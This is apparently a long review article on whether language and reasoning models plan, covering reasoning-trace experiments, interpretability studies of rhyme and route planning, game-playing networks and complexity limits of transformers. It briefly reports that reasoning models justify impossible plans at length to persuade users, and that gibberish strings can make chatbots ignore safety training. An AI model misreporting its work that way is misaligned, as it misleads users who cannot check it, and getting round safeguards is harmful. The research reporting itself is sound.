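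In 2024, before o1, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that autoregressive language models cannot by themselves plan or check their own work. Slides for a tutorial that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, included the claim that the models "fall flat on the lowly 3-block stacking problem". In an article for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Kambhampati had also dismissed any future gains from further training as mere retrieval.

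When o1 appeared, Kambhampati's group put it in a new category. The title of their first evaluation, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, separates large reasoning models from language models, so a success by o1 would not refute the group's claim that language models can't plan. A follow-up article, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025), called the new models a clear step up and credited them with the first real progress on Mystery Blocksworld, but left open whether they had moved beyond approximate retrieval. This was a concession, because the group's main evidence that language models relied on retrieval had been their failure on Mystery Blocksworld.

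But the same article weakens the case for the new category. It explains that a model such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the same architecture as any other language model and produces every token in the same way. Only its training differs. If so, R1 is an autoregressive language model, and its valid plans contradict the 2024 claim unless planning means more than producing valid plans. Kambhampati thinks it does, because he also requires a guarantee. He has therefore changed his prediction about scores but kept this requirement, which no score can meet. He had stated it before o1 existed, so he didn't invent it to explain away o1.

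Kambhampati's most recent writing is mostly about the text that reasoning models produce before they answer. In a 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, he and his colleagues argue that this text need not mean anything to a human reader. In July 2026 he gave an invited talk on the same theme, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a workshop on planning with language models.

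Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, has changed his view less. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he traces his main objection, that neural networks extrapolate poorly, to an experiment with infants that he published in 1999. He also endorses Kambhampati's criticism of reasoning traces.

Among the optimists, Corrêa and colleagues changed their verdict most clearly. They cite their earlier 2025 work, which found that reasoning models cost far more to run than classical planners without matching their performance. After testing newer models, they wrote that the question "can LLMs plan?" is settling, and that it would be more productive to ask what to build with models that can. They compared models with planners both times, so they changed their minds because of the results rather than a new definition of planning. Their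 verdict is fair if the question is whether models can produce valid plans, but it doesn't settle how the models find them. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's leap over earlier models likely came from its training on problems that require reasoning, and they suggest that understanding why such models can plan could reveal something about planning itself.

### How a checker's work could end up inside a model

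Kambhampati still has to explain why the scores rose so much. His account has four steps:

1. A language model that has read many worked solutions attempts a problem several times, and reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts whose answers a checking program approves.
2. The model now needs fewer attempts to find a correct answer, so developers can move on to longer and harder problems.
3. Developers may then train other models on the approved answers and the text that led to them, which is known as distillation.
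4. When a user asks for a plan, the model writes one, and no program checks it.

On this account, the models' apparent skill at planning comes from the checker. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training as compiling the checker's signal into the generator, or compiling reasoning into retrieval. They quote a saying attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, that intelligence means shifting the test part of "generate and test" into the generate part.

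A plan validator never approves an invalid plan, but a model trained on its verdicts only becomes more likely to write a valid one. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore think that reasoning models generate better guesses, which still need to be checked when someone uses the model. They also report that when the models are given unsolvable problems, they produce impossible plans and justify them at length, which could persuade a user who can't check the plans.

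The training works only if the model sometimes succeeds without help. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 81% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, the figure falls to less than 2%, and the checker almost never has a correct plan to approve. The checker only selects among plans that the model has written, so it seems odd to credit the checker alone.

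Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve performance. They suggest, as a speculation, that the tokens work like an addition to the user's prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* for which

P(the model solves *T* when given *T* + *A*) > P(the model solves *T* when given *T* alone).

Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write such text for itself. The inequality does not require *A* to make sense to a person. Other researchers have found strings of gibberish that make chatbots ignore their safety training, so unreadable text can change what a model writes next.

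### Mazes with the wrong traces

R1 may write dozens of pages in ordinary language on a simple question, so its trace is hard to check for correctness. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models on traces that a program could check line by line. Their models had about 380 million weights and were trained from scratch.

The task was to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. For each training maze, the researchers ran A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded what it did. A* gives every cell *n* that it reaches a score

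*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go, here the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It continues from the cell with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. The trace lists each cell that A* adds to its list of candidates and each one it has finished with. Some models learned to write the trace and then the route.

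Other models learned from swapped traces. They saw the same mazes and the same correct routes, but the trace in between came from a different maze, with a different start and goal. The researchers used one set of 500,000 mazes without loops and another with randomly placed walls, then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of the type it had trained on:

| What the model learned from | Loop-free mazes: valid routes | Valid traces among these | Random walls: valid routes | Valid traces among these |
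|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces and routes | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped traces and correct routes | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Correct traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped traces, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones, although the traces they produced were never valid. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the route, raised every score. In the mazes with random walls, it also cut the share of valid traces by almost half. A model can therefore get better at finding routes while its trace becomes a worse record of a search.

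Valmeekam and colleagues overstate the case when they describe a pronounced lack of correlation between correct traces and correct routes. In familiar loop-free mazes, nearly 98% of the valid routes came with a valid trace. But in a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share fell from 88% for mazes of the difficulty seen in training to 52% for the hardest ones.

They also varied how many of the training traces were swapped. Swapping a few lowered the score, but swapping all of them brought it back up, and they concluded that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. One possible explanation is that a model trained on correct traces learns to rely on them, so a mistake in the trace spoils the route, while a model trained entirely on swapped traces learns to ignore their content. A model trained on a mixture would be unable to tell which traces are reliable. Neither this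 explanation nor the paper accounts for why an irrelevant trace is so much better than none.

The result weakens the case for treating a trace as evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the models weren't planning. A trace about another maze gives no information about the route through this one. The model still found a route 83% of the time, so it must have worked the route out in its activations or while writing it down.

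It is also uncertain how far the findings from these models apply to R1 or Gemini. Valmeekam and colleagues broke the link between trace and problem and showed that a model could work without it, but a reasoning model might still use the link when it has one. They report broadly similar results for a model with 8 billion weights that had already been trained on ordinary text, which is some evidence that the findings apply more widely. The direct test is to change a reasoning model's trace and see what happens to its answer.

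### Which parts of the text make a difference?

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on the game Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama only 30%.

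The researchers had another language model search the intermediate text for four habits: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before the training, Qwen's text contained far more of them than Llama's. To test whether this mattered, the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, and it then improved as much as Qwen.

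Two controls show that this is more than a correlation. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so having room to write more tokens was not enough. When the examples displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers, Llama did as well as it did with right ones. Both Gandhi and colleagues and Valmeekam and colleagues found that training examples don't need correct reasoning. Their results conflict on whether the content matters at all, since filler did nothing for Llama but irrelevant traces greatly helped the maze models. The settings differ a lot, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

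Trying one combination in Countdown, seeing that it misses the target and trying another counts as search under the process criterion. Later in training, Qwen often stopped writing comments such as "too high" and just listed attempts until one reached the target. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. The resulting behaviour is closer to organised trial and error than to thinking a problem through from the goal.

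In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested individual sentences in a model's reasoning traces. The model had 14 billion weights and had been trained on R1's output. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and for each problem they took one trace that led to a correct answer and one that didn't. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

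At each sentence, the researchers let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it, so that it wrote a new sentence there instead. They ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original. The importance of a sentence *S* is then

*D*[p(answer when a different sentence replaces *S*) ‖ p(answer when *S* stays)],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a sentence makes no difference to the answers, its importance is zero. If a problem has two possible answers and replacing the sentence moves the chances from 80–20 to 50–50, its importance is about 0.22.

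Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that chose an approach, or that expressed doubt and turned back, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, had found that calculations matter most. But a calculation may be bound to follow once the model has chosen its approach, and Bogdan and colleagues' method attributes the calculation's effect to that choice.

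One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Multiplying more carefully would not correct this mistake, so the model has to re-examine its approach.

A later experiment suggests the same thing. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model took over from an ordinary one for a few tokens at a time. Tokens involved in planning made up 1.9% of the ordinary model's text but 33.3% of the tokens the reasoning model replaced. It rarely replaced routine arithmetic.

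These studies make it hard to argue that the intermediate text has no effect on the answer, but they provide little evidence about planning problems. In them, "planning" means a sentence like "let's convert this to decimal first", which has no preconditions and no goal state. Bogdan and colleagues also relied on another language model to sort the sentences into types. Kambhampati and colleagues can reply that changing the text would naturally change the answer, since a model predicts each token from the ones before it. They claim only that any meaning in the text may be a coincidence, left over from human writing in the training data.

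A view between these two is that the text works as storage. A model's forward pass ends when it has produced a token, and *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the written tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next. Someone who reads them as English may misunderstand what they do. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers removed everything except numbers and symbols from the intermediate text for arithmetic and similar tasks. The scores hardly changed, so they depended mainly on the stored results. By analogy, a model solving a planning problem would need to write down where each block is but could leave out every "wait" and "let me think".

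### Do harder problems get longer traces?

Developers argue for reasoning models on the grounds that some problems need more computation than others. Adding a pair of two-digit numbers takes up to three single-digit additions, while a pair of four-digit numbers takes up to seven. A model that writes intermediate tokens can do more computation on harder problems, but one that must answer at once can't. DeepSeek's paper on R1 also highlighted an "aha moment", in which the model wrote as though it had suddenly noticed something and then changed its approach. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that a model can extend how far ahead it effectively plans by writing more tokens, without any change to its architecture. This is an interpretation, and the paper doesn't test it on planning problems.

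Kambhampati and colleagues answer that language models have always written answers of different lengths, and that a long trace doesn't necessarily mean the problem is hard. Valmeekam and colleagues checked this with their mazes, measuring difficulty by the number of operations the A* search algorithm needed. On familiar loop-free mazes, ranking the problems by trace length gave almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes of the other type, the correlation was 0.02. The same model solved five of 100 grids that contained no maze, and it often ran past its limit of 32,000 tokens. Trace length seemed to depend on how unfamiliar a problem was.

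The model had learned to copy A* traces of the right length, so the near-perfect correlation isn't evidence of adaptive effort either. But this also makes the experiment less informative about reasoning models, which learn how much to write from whether their answers succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides better evidence. Corrêa and colleagues found that it wrote many more tokens when a problem had random names, although renaming leaves the search exactly as hard. This fits the sceptics' view that length reflects unfamiliarity, but Gemini may instead have needed the extra tokens to keep track of meaningless strings.

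Psychologists are having a similar argument. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The same journal printed two critical replies in 2026, one of which objected that correlation doesn't establish causation.

Corrêa and colleagues judged which disguised domains Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognised by reading its reasoning tokens, which they say the Gemini models expose. Kambhampati and colleagues say that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, withholds the real tokens. If that is right, Corrêa and colleagues may have read summaries, and Gemini could have identified Spanner or Rovers in text that nobody outside Google saw. The scores on the renamed problems would still be valid, but the evidence that Gemini didn't recognise half of the domains would be weaker.

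### Does learning from a checker rule out planning?

Even if Kambhampati's account of the training is entirely correct, it explains only where the model's ability came from. Whether the model plans depends on what it does when it gets a new problem.

People also learn to plan from feedback. The volunteers who played four-in-a-row against a computer learned from wins and losses, and with practice they looked further ahead. They did the planning themselves, although the rules of the game decided who won. The chess program AlphaZero also learned from the results of games against itself, and it searches through possible moves every time it plays. Kambhampati and colleagues even suggest using its style of training to teach models to produce more effective intermediate tokens.

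Sceptics could answer that AlphaZero has a search procedure that its programmers wrote, while R1 has only what it learned in training. The Sokoban networks are a better comparison because they had no built-in search either. They also learned from rewards, and researchers found plans in their activations. Learning from a checker therefore doesn't prevent a system from forming plans.

It doesn't ensure that a system forms them either. The same rewards could produce a collection of recipes, each for one kind of problem, or a general ability to try out actions and compare the results. The phrase "compiling reasoning into retrieval" fits the recipes but not the general ability, because a model that has learned how to search still has to carry out the search.

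The account makes one prediction that separates these possibilities. If training has only compiled the checker's verdicts, a model should do much worse on problems that are larger than those it trained on, or that come from domains where no checker marked its attempts. Gemini's results with random names seem to count against that prediction, but outsiders don't know which problems Google trained it on. Google may have used a plan validator and thousands of competition-style problems, or neither. With the Sokoban networks, researchers could look at the activations instead of guessing from the training.

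## Do language models plan ahead inside the network?

Researchers have also studied the activations of language models. Most test whether a model has already chosen a later word while still writing the words before it. They usually study short pieces of ordinary writing without intermediate tokens, such as the second line of a couplet. If the model has a plan, it must be inside the network, because the text doesn't state it.

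### How to look for a later word

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. To find out what a feature represents, they look at the passages that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of these contain the word "green", they label the feature "green".

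A "rabbit" feature that becomes active several words before the model writes "rabbit" doesn't prove that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many of its later tokens from its activations, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

So the researchers also suppress the feature, or activate one that was inactive, and let the model continue writing. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning has two parts: forward planning, in which the feature causes the model to write the later word, and backward planning, in which the feature also affects the words leading up to that word. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin in a way that will make it write "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning only, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

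### A rhyme for "grab it"

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, and these had activated the features for the two candidate words. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only at the end of the line.

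When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line differs from the original starting at the fourth word, well before the rhyme. In the original, the "rabbit" features had promoted a group of features for comparisons, which led Claude to write "like". The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" at one token after another, but this changed the final word only at the line break.

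The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymed, but "green" made sense in it, so the feature probably affected the earlier words as well as the last one.

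Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. They also say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample. The experiment shows that a language model can plan a line of verse, but not how often models do.

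### Stricter tests on smaller models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so later studies used models that anyone can download. Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The test for planning is whether suppressing a feature for a later word also changes the words leading up to it, and no feature in Gemma passed. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. The model seems to have chosen the word only then, based on the sound of the first line and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Gemma's rhyme is as good as Claude's, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of planning.

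The results on computer code were mixed. Nainani and colleagues used 60 short Python exercises that the model could solve. They classified the model as planning on 13, improvising on 11, and neither on the other 36. In some of those 36, the later token was already in the prompt, so the model might have been attending to a word it had read. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

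In one exercise, the model had to write a Python program that sorts pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because Python counts from 0. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never wrote the 1, and the program failed its test.

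They also tested the base version of Gemma, which hasn't had the further training to follow instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both a "2" from the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the correct one when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature. Like Claude with "rabbit" and "habit", the model had two possible continuations available at once. That is part of what the process criterion requires, but the experiments don't show that either model predicted where each option would lead and compared the results.

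### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Their main task used 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model had to continue with "a" or "an". The correct answer is "a" for 353 of them, so a model could score 77% without looking ahead by always writing "a", as the two smallest models did. Only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

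The smaller models sometimes represented the later word internally but failed to use it. In another task, some dogs leave and the model must write how many are left. Several models could calculate that one dog remained, but they still wrote "are" instead of "is" before the number.

To check whether the larger models were using the planned noun, the researchers set its features to zero in examples the models had got right. This made the models worse at choosing "an". In examples the models had got wrong, multiplying the same features by five made them much better at choosing "an", whereas multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the models need the planned noun only to override it.

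Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely by direct association. The effect was much weaker when they boosted the feature while holding all the others fixed, so most of it must pass through other features, including ones that select the article. Even so, the model works back only a step or two from the noun.

They found much less planning in couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme for about 60% of 985 opening lines. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line, and it picked up the rhyming sound from the first line only near the end. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. The Qwen models carried the rhyme forward but showed little sign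 of choosing earlier words to fit it.

### A simpler method with more positive results

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, describe planning of this sort as universal, and report it in models with as few as 1 billion weights. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion weights, using a method that doesn't require features. To change a rhyme with "wing" into a rhyme with "light", for instance, they computed

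*s* = 1.5 × (average activation for first lines that rhyme with "light" − average activation for first lines that rhyme with "wing").

The researchers computed each average over 85 lines, then added the vector *s* to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one case, this changed a Gemma model's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

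Adding *s* at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but this is weak evidence of planning, because the edit may simply make the model treat "wing" as if it were a word like "night". A model that didn't plan its line and used the first line's last word only when choosing the rhyme, as the Qwen models mostly did, would still rhyme with the altered sound. Adding *s* at the line break, which is closer to the Claude experiment, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

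A different test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text indicated that a rhyme was needed. When the models had written the lines while being steered toward a different rhyme, they produced that rhyme about as often. The earlier words in the second line must therefore have made the rhyme more likely.

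Part of the apparent contradiction with Hanna and Ameisen's results comes from what each study counts as success. Maar and colleagues also steered models towards a different answer to a question, for example from "eye" to "heart", and all 23 models used "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. A small shift passes that test, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's models had to choose "an" without help, and the smallest ones never did. Both studies found weaker effects in smaller models.

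The disagreement about couplets may also be smaller than it looks. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two components that copy information from the end of the first line and matter mainly towards the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features that prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night". Both results would make sense if these models often prepare a rhyme over the last few words, while Claude could shape most of a line around it.

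Maar and colleagues mention another possible sign of planning in intermediate tokens. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write out reasoning that leads to it, so they must already have had that answer when they began. But the hint puts the answer in the prompt, and Nainani and colleagues decline to classify such cases.

### How far ahead, and how many routes?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on tasks that require different amounts of looking ahead. They summarised everything a model had computed while reading the prompt as a code *A*, and its state just before writing a later token as a code *B*. They then calculated the mutual information between the two:

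*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where the sum covers every pair of codes. The result is zero if knowing *A* tells you nothing about *B*, and it rises as *A* becomes more informative.

In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar in which mostly nearby words constrain each other. Information about later tokens dropped to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the other task, a small planning problem, the model read a shuffled list of links between numbered points and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Information about later steps did not fade in the same way. When the route had two intermediate points, the model's early computation contained more information about the second, which is next to the goal, than about the first. The researchers compare this to a person working backwards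 from the goal.

Each of these problems had two correct routes and a decoy. For problems the model solved, the researchers compared how much its early computation revealed about the correct route it didn't take and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that it revealed more about the unused correct route. They tested models trained in the usual way and models trained to predict several tokens at once:

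| Route length and training | Information about unused correct route ÷ information about decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points, next token only | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points, several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points, next token only | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points, several tokens at once | 1.82 | 85% |

A model with information about two routes is closer to searching than one that prepares a single rhyme. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured a statistical association and didn't edit the activations, so we don't know whether the models compared the routes or even used the information, which they may have only picked up while reading the links. The ratio also falls sharply on routes of six points, which are still very short by planning competition standards.

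### Plans in game-playing networks

The evidence is stronger for networks that play games. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network with only 1.29 million weights. They trained probes, simple statistical models that read one piece of information from a network's activations. One probe read the direction in which the network would next push a box from each square. It could read moves some 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

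The researchers then edited the network's state to say something different and counted how often its next action changed to match:

| What the probe reads | Prediction score (maximum 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, counting the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
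| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Edits to a box's direction often failed when the new direction would have taken the box somewhere it could get stuck. To allow for this, the last column counts a success if at least one alternative direction worked without causing such a deadlock. The player's direction was fairly easy to read, but editing it rarely changed what the player did. The network seems to use the box directions as its plan.

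This plan becomes longer and more accurate as the network does more computation. Giving the network six extra computation steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network also learned by itself to gain time for computation, sometimes walking in circles before it made an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

Bush and colleagues watched plans form in a similar network. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. To check that their probes weren't solving the puzzles themselves, they trained other probes on the board alone, and these did far worse.

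There is similar evidence from chess. According to Nainani and colleagues, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns.

Planning can therefore emerge from training, but this doesn't show that it has emerged in language models, because the Sokoban networks had several advantages. They trained on a single game in which careless moves can't always be undone. Their internal state has a part for each square of the board. They also run the same three layers three times before every move and carry their state over to the next move. A language model has to predict every kind of text, and very little of that text depends on this sort of planning.

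Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary language-model training may also do little to encourage planning. Suppose a model in training predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant". The training procedure supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from what it wrote, and a bad early choice can make it miss the reward. Reasoning models might therefore plan more than the models in these studies, but the studies didn't test this.

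### How much does a rhyme prove?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still say that choosing a rhyme is very different from solving a planning problem. Claude's single goal was to end a line with "rabbit", and many plausible lines would have done so. The three-block problem, by contrast, has subgoals that interfere with each other and only one six-action solution.

A couplet poses a mild version of this difficulty. The second line has to rhyme and make sense, and if a model didn't account for the rhyme until the end, there might be no suitable word left. But the result would only be a weak line of verse, not an invalid plan.

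Maar and colleagues largely accept this objection, citing Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about the constant time models spend on each token. But they reply that models may still plan in a simpler, heuristic way. They point out that people also plan ahead when they speak, despite their limited ability to plan in general, and that limited planning is enough to produce a rhyme.

The rhyme study refutes the claim that a model trained to predict the next token can't look beyond it. Claude wrote "like" because of a word that came three words later. Kambhampati's comparison of language models to n-gram models might suggest that this couldn't happen, but his argument about planning problems doesn't depend on that comparison.

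None of these experiments looked inside a language model while it was solving a problem like Blocksworld. The path-finding experiment comes closest, but it used very small models trained specifically for that task. The results therefore don't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro solves competition problems. It can write out possible steps before it answers, so it may not need to hold much of its plan in its activations at any one time.

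## Does complexity theory rule out transformers as planners?

Kambhampati and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on tests of particular models. It starts from how a language model computes:

1. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard the question is.
2. Principled reasoning takes more computation on some questions than on others, and on some questions nobody can set a limit in advance.
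3. So a language model that answers such questions in a single token isn't reasoning in a principled way, even when it is right.

Premise 1 is almost exactly right. Each token takes a little longer as the text grows, but no longer for a hard question than for an easy one of the same length. Kambhampati and colleagues' example for premise 2 is the logic question described earlier, on which a method may never finish. A classical planning problem, however, has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle try them all and finish. Whether the argument applies to planning depends on how much computation planning needs and how much a transformer can do.

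### How hard is planning?

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with *n*, the length of the question. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, which means in at most *n*² or *n*³ steps, for example, rather than 2ⁿ.
- NP contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
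- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each class includes the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. He used repeated halving to show that polynomial memory is enough. Suppose a problem has 20 facts, each true or false. That allows about a million states, and a plan might need almost as many actions. Instead of storing the plan, the program picks a possible halfway state and checks whether half a million actions can lead from the start to that state, and another half a million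 from there to the goal. It splits each half in the same way, and after 20 splits it only checks single actions. It never stores more than about 20 states at once, but it may run for an extremely long time because it tries every halfway state at every level.

Bylander translated computation into planning to show that no problem in PSPACE is harder than planning. Each step a computer could take becomes an action, whose preconditions describe the machine before the step and whose effects describe the change. A planner that quickly solved every planning problem could therefore quickly answer any question in PSPACE. The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

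But this result is about the worst cases, and many domains are far easier. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proved that finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. It also showed that the difficulty doesn't come from the kind of interaction in the three-block problem. A simple rule handles that interaction and finds the shortest plan in the three-block problem: move a block to its final place as soon as everything beneath that place is finished, and otherwise put a block that is in the way on the table.

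The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go straight to its final place because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go to the table first. With a single deadlock, it doesn't matter which. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one block to the table may resolve several, and choosing the smallest set of blocks to move there is NP-hard. Choosing arbitrarily still gives a valid plan, at most twice as long as the shortest.

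In Blocksworld, a short rule handles the best-known interaction between subgoals. This matters for the sceptics' case because they regard such interactions as the part of planning that language models can't do. Most of the tests in this debate accept any valid plan, so the hardness of finding a shortest plan doesn't explain why models fail them.

### What can a transformer work out in one pass?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Theorists compare this to a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each gate takes the previous one's output as an input. The class TC⁰ contains the questions that circuits can answer with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates may compute "and", "or", "not"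 and "majority", which is true if more than half of its inputs are true.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a transformer that has to answer at once can answer only questions in TC⁰. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. The proof also assumes that the precision of the model's stored numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A model with a fixed number of digits could do even less.

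This limit affects planning directly. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. This is planning in its simplest form, with points as states and links as actions. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class this problem belongs to, no transformer can solve it for networks of every size without intermediate steps. Researchers expect that TC⁰ is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved even that TC⁰ differs from P.

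For planning in general, the limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Any question in TC⁰ can be answered with a logarithmic amount of memory, and computer scientists have proved that some questions in PSPACE need more than that. Kambhampati and colleagues are therefore right that a transformer that must say yes or no at once cannot decide, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists.

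However, a plan usually takes more passes to write than a yes-or-no answer. Each action a model writes becomes input for the next, so a longer plan gets more computation even if the model starts writing it straight away. Only the first action has to come from the problem description alone. If each later action in a domain can be worked out easily from the actions before it, the one-pass limit may not matter.

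### What do intermediate tokens add?

A model that writes intermediate tokens can do much more. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much, depending on the number of tokens:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Answer only questions in TC⁰, so it probably can't find out whether a route exists |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and probably still not the route question |
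| About *n* | Imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and switches between a fixed number of states |
| About *n*² | Find out whether a route exists |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Answer exactly the questions in P |

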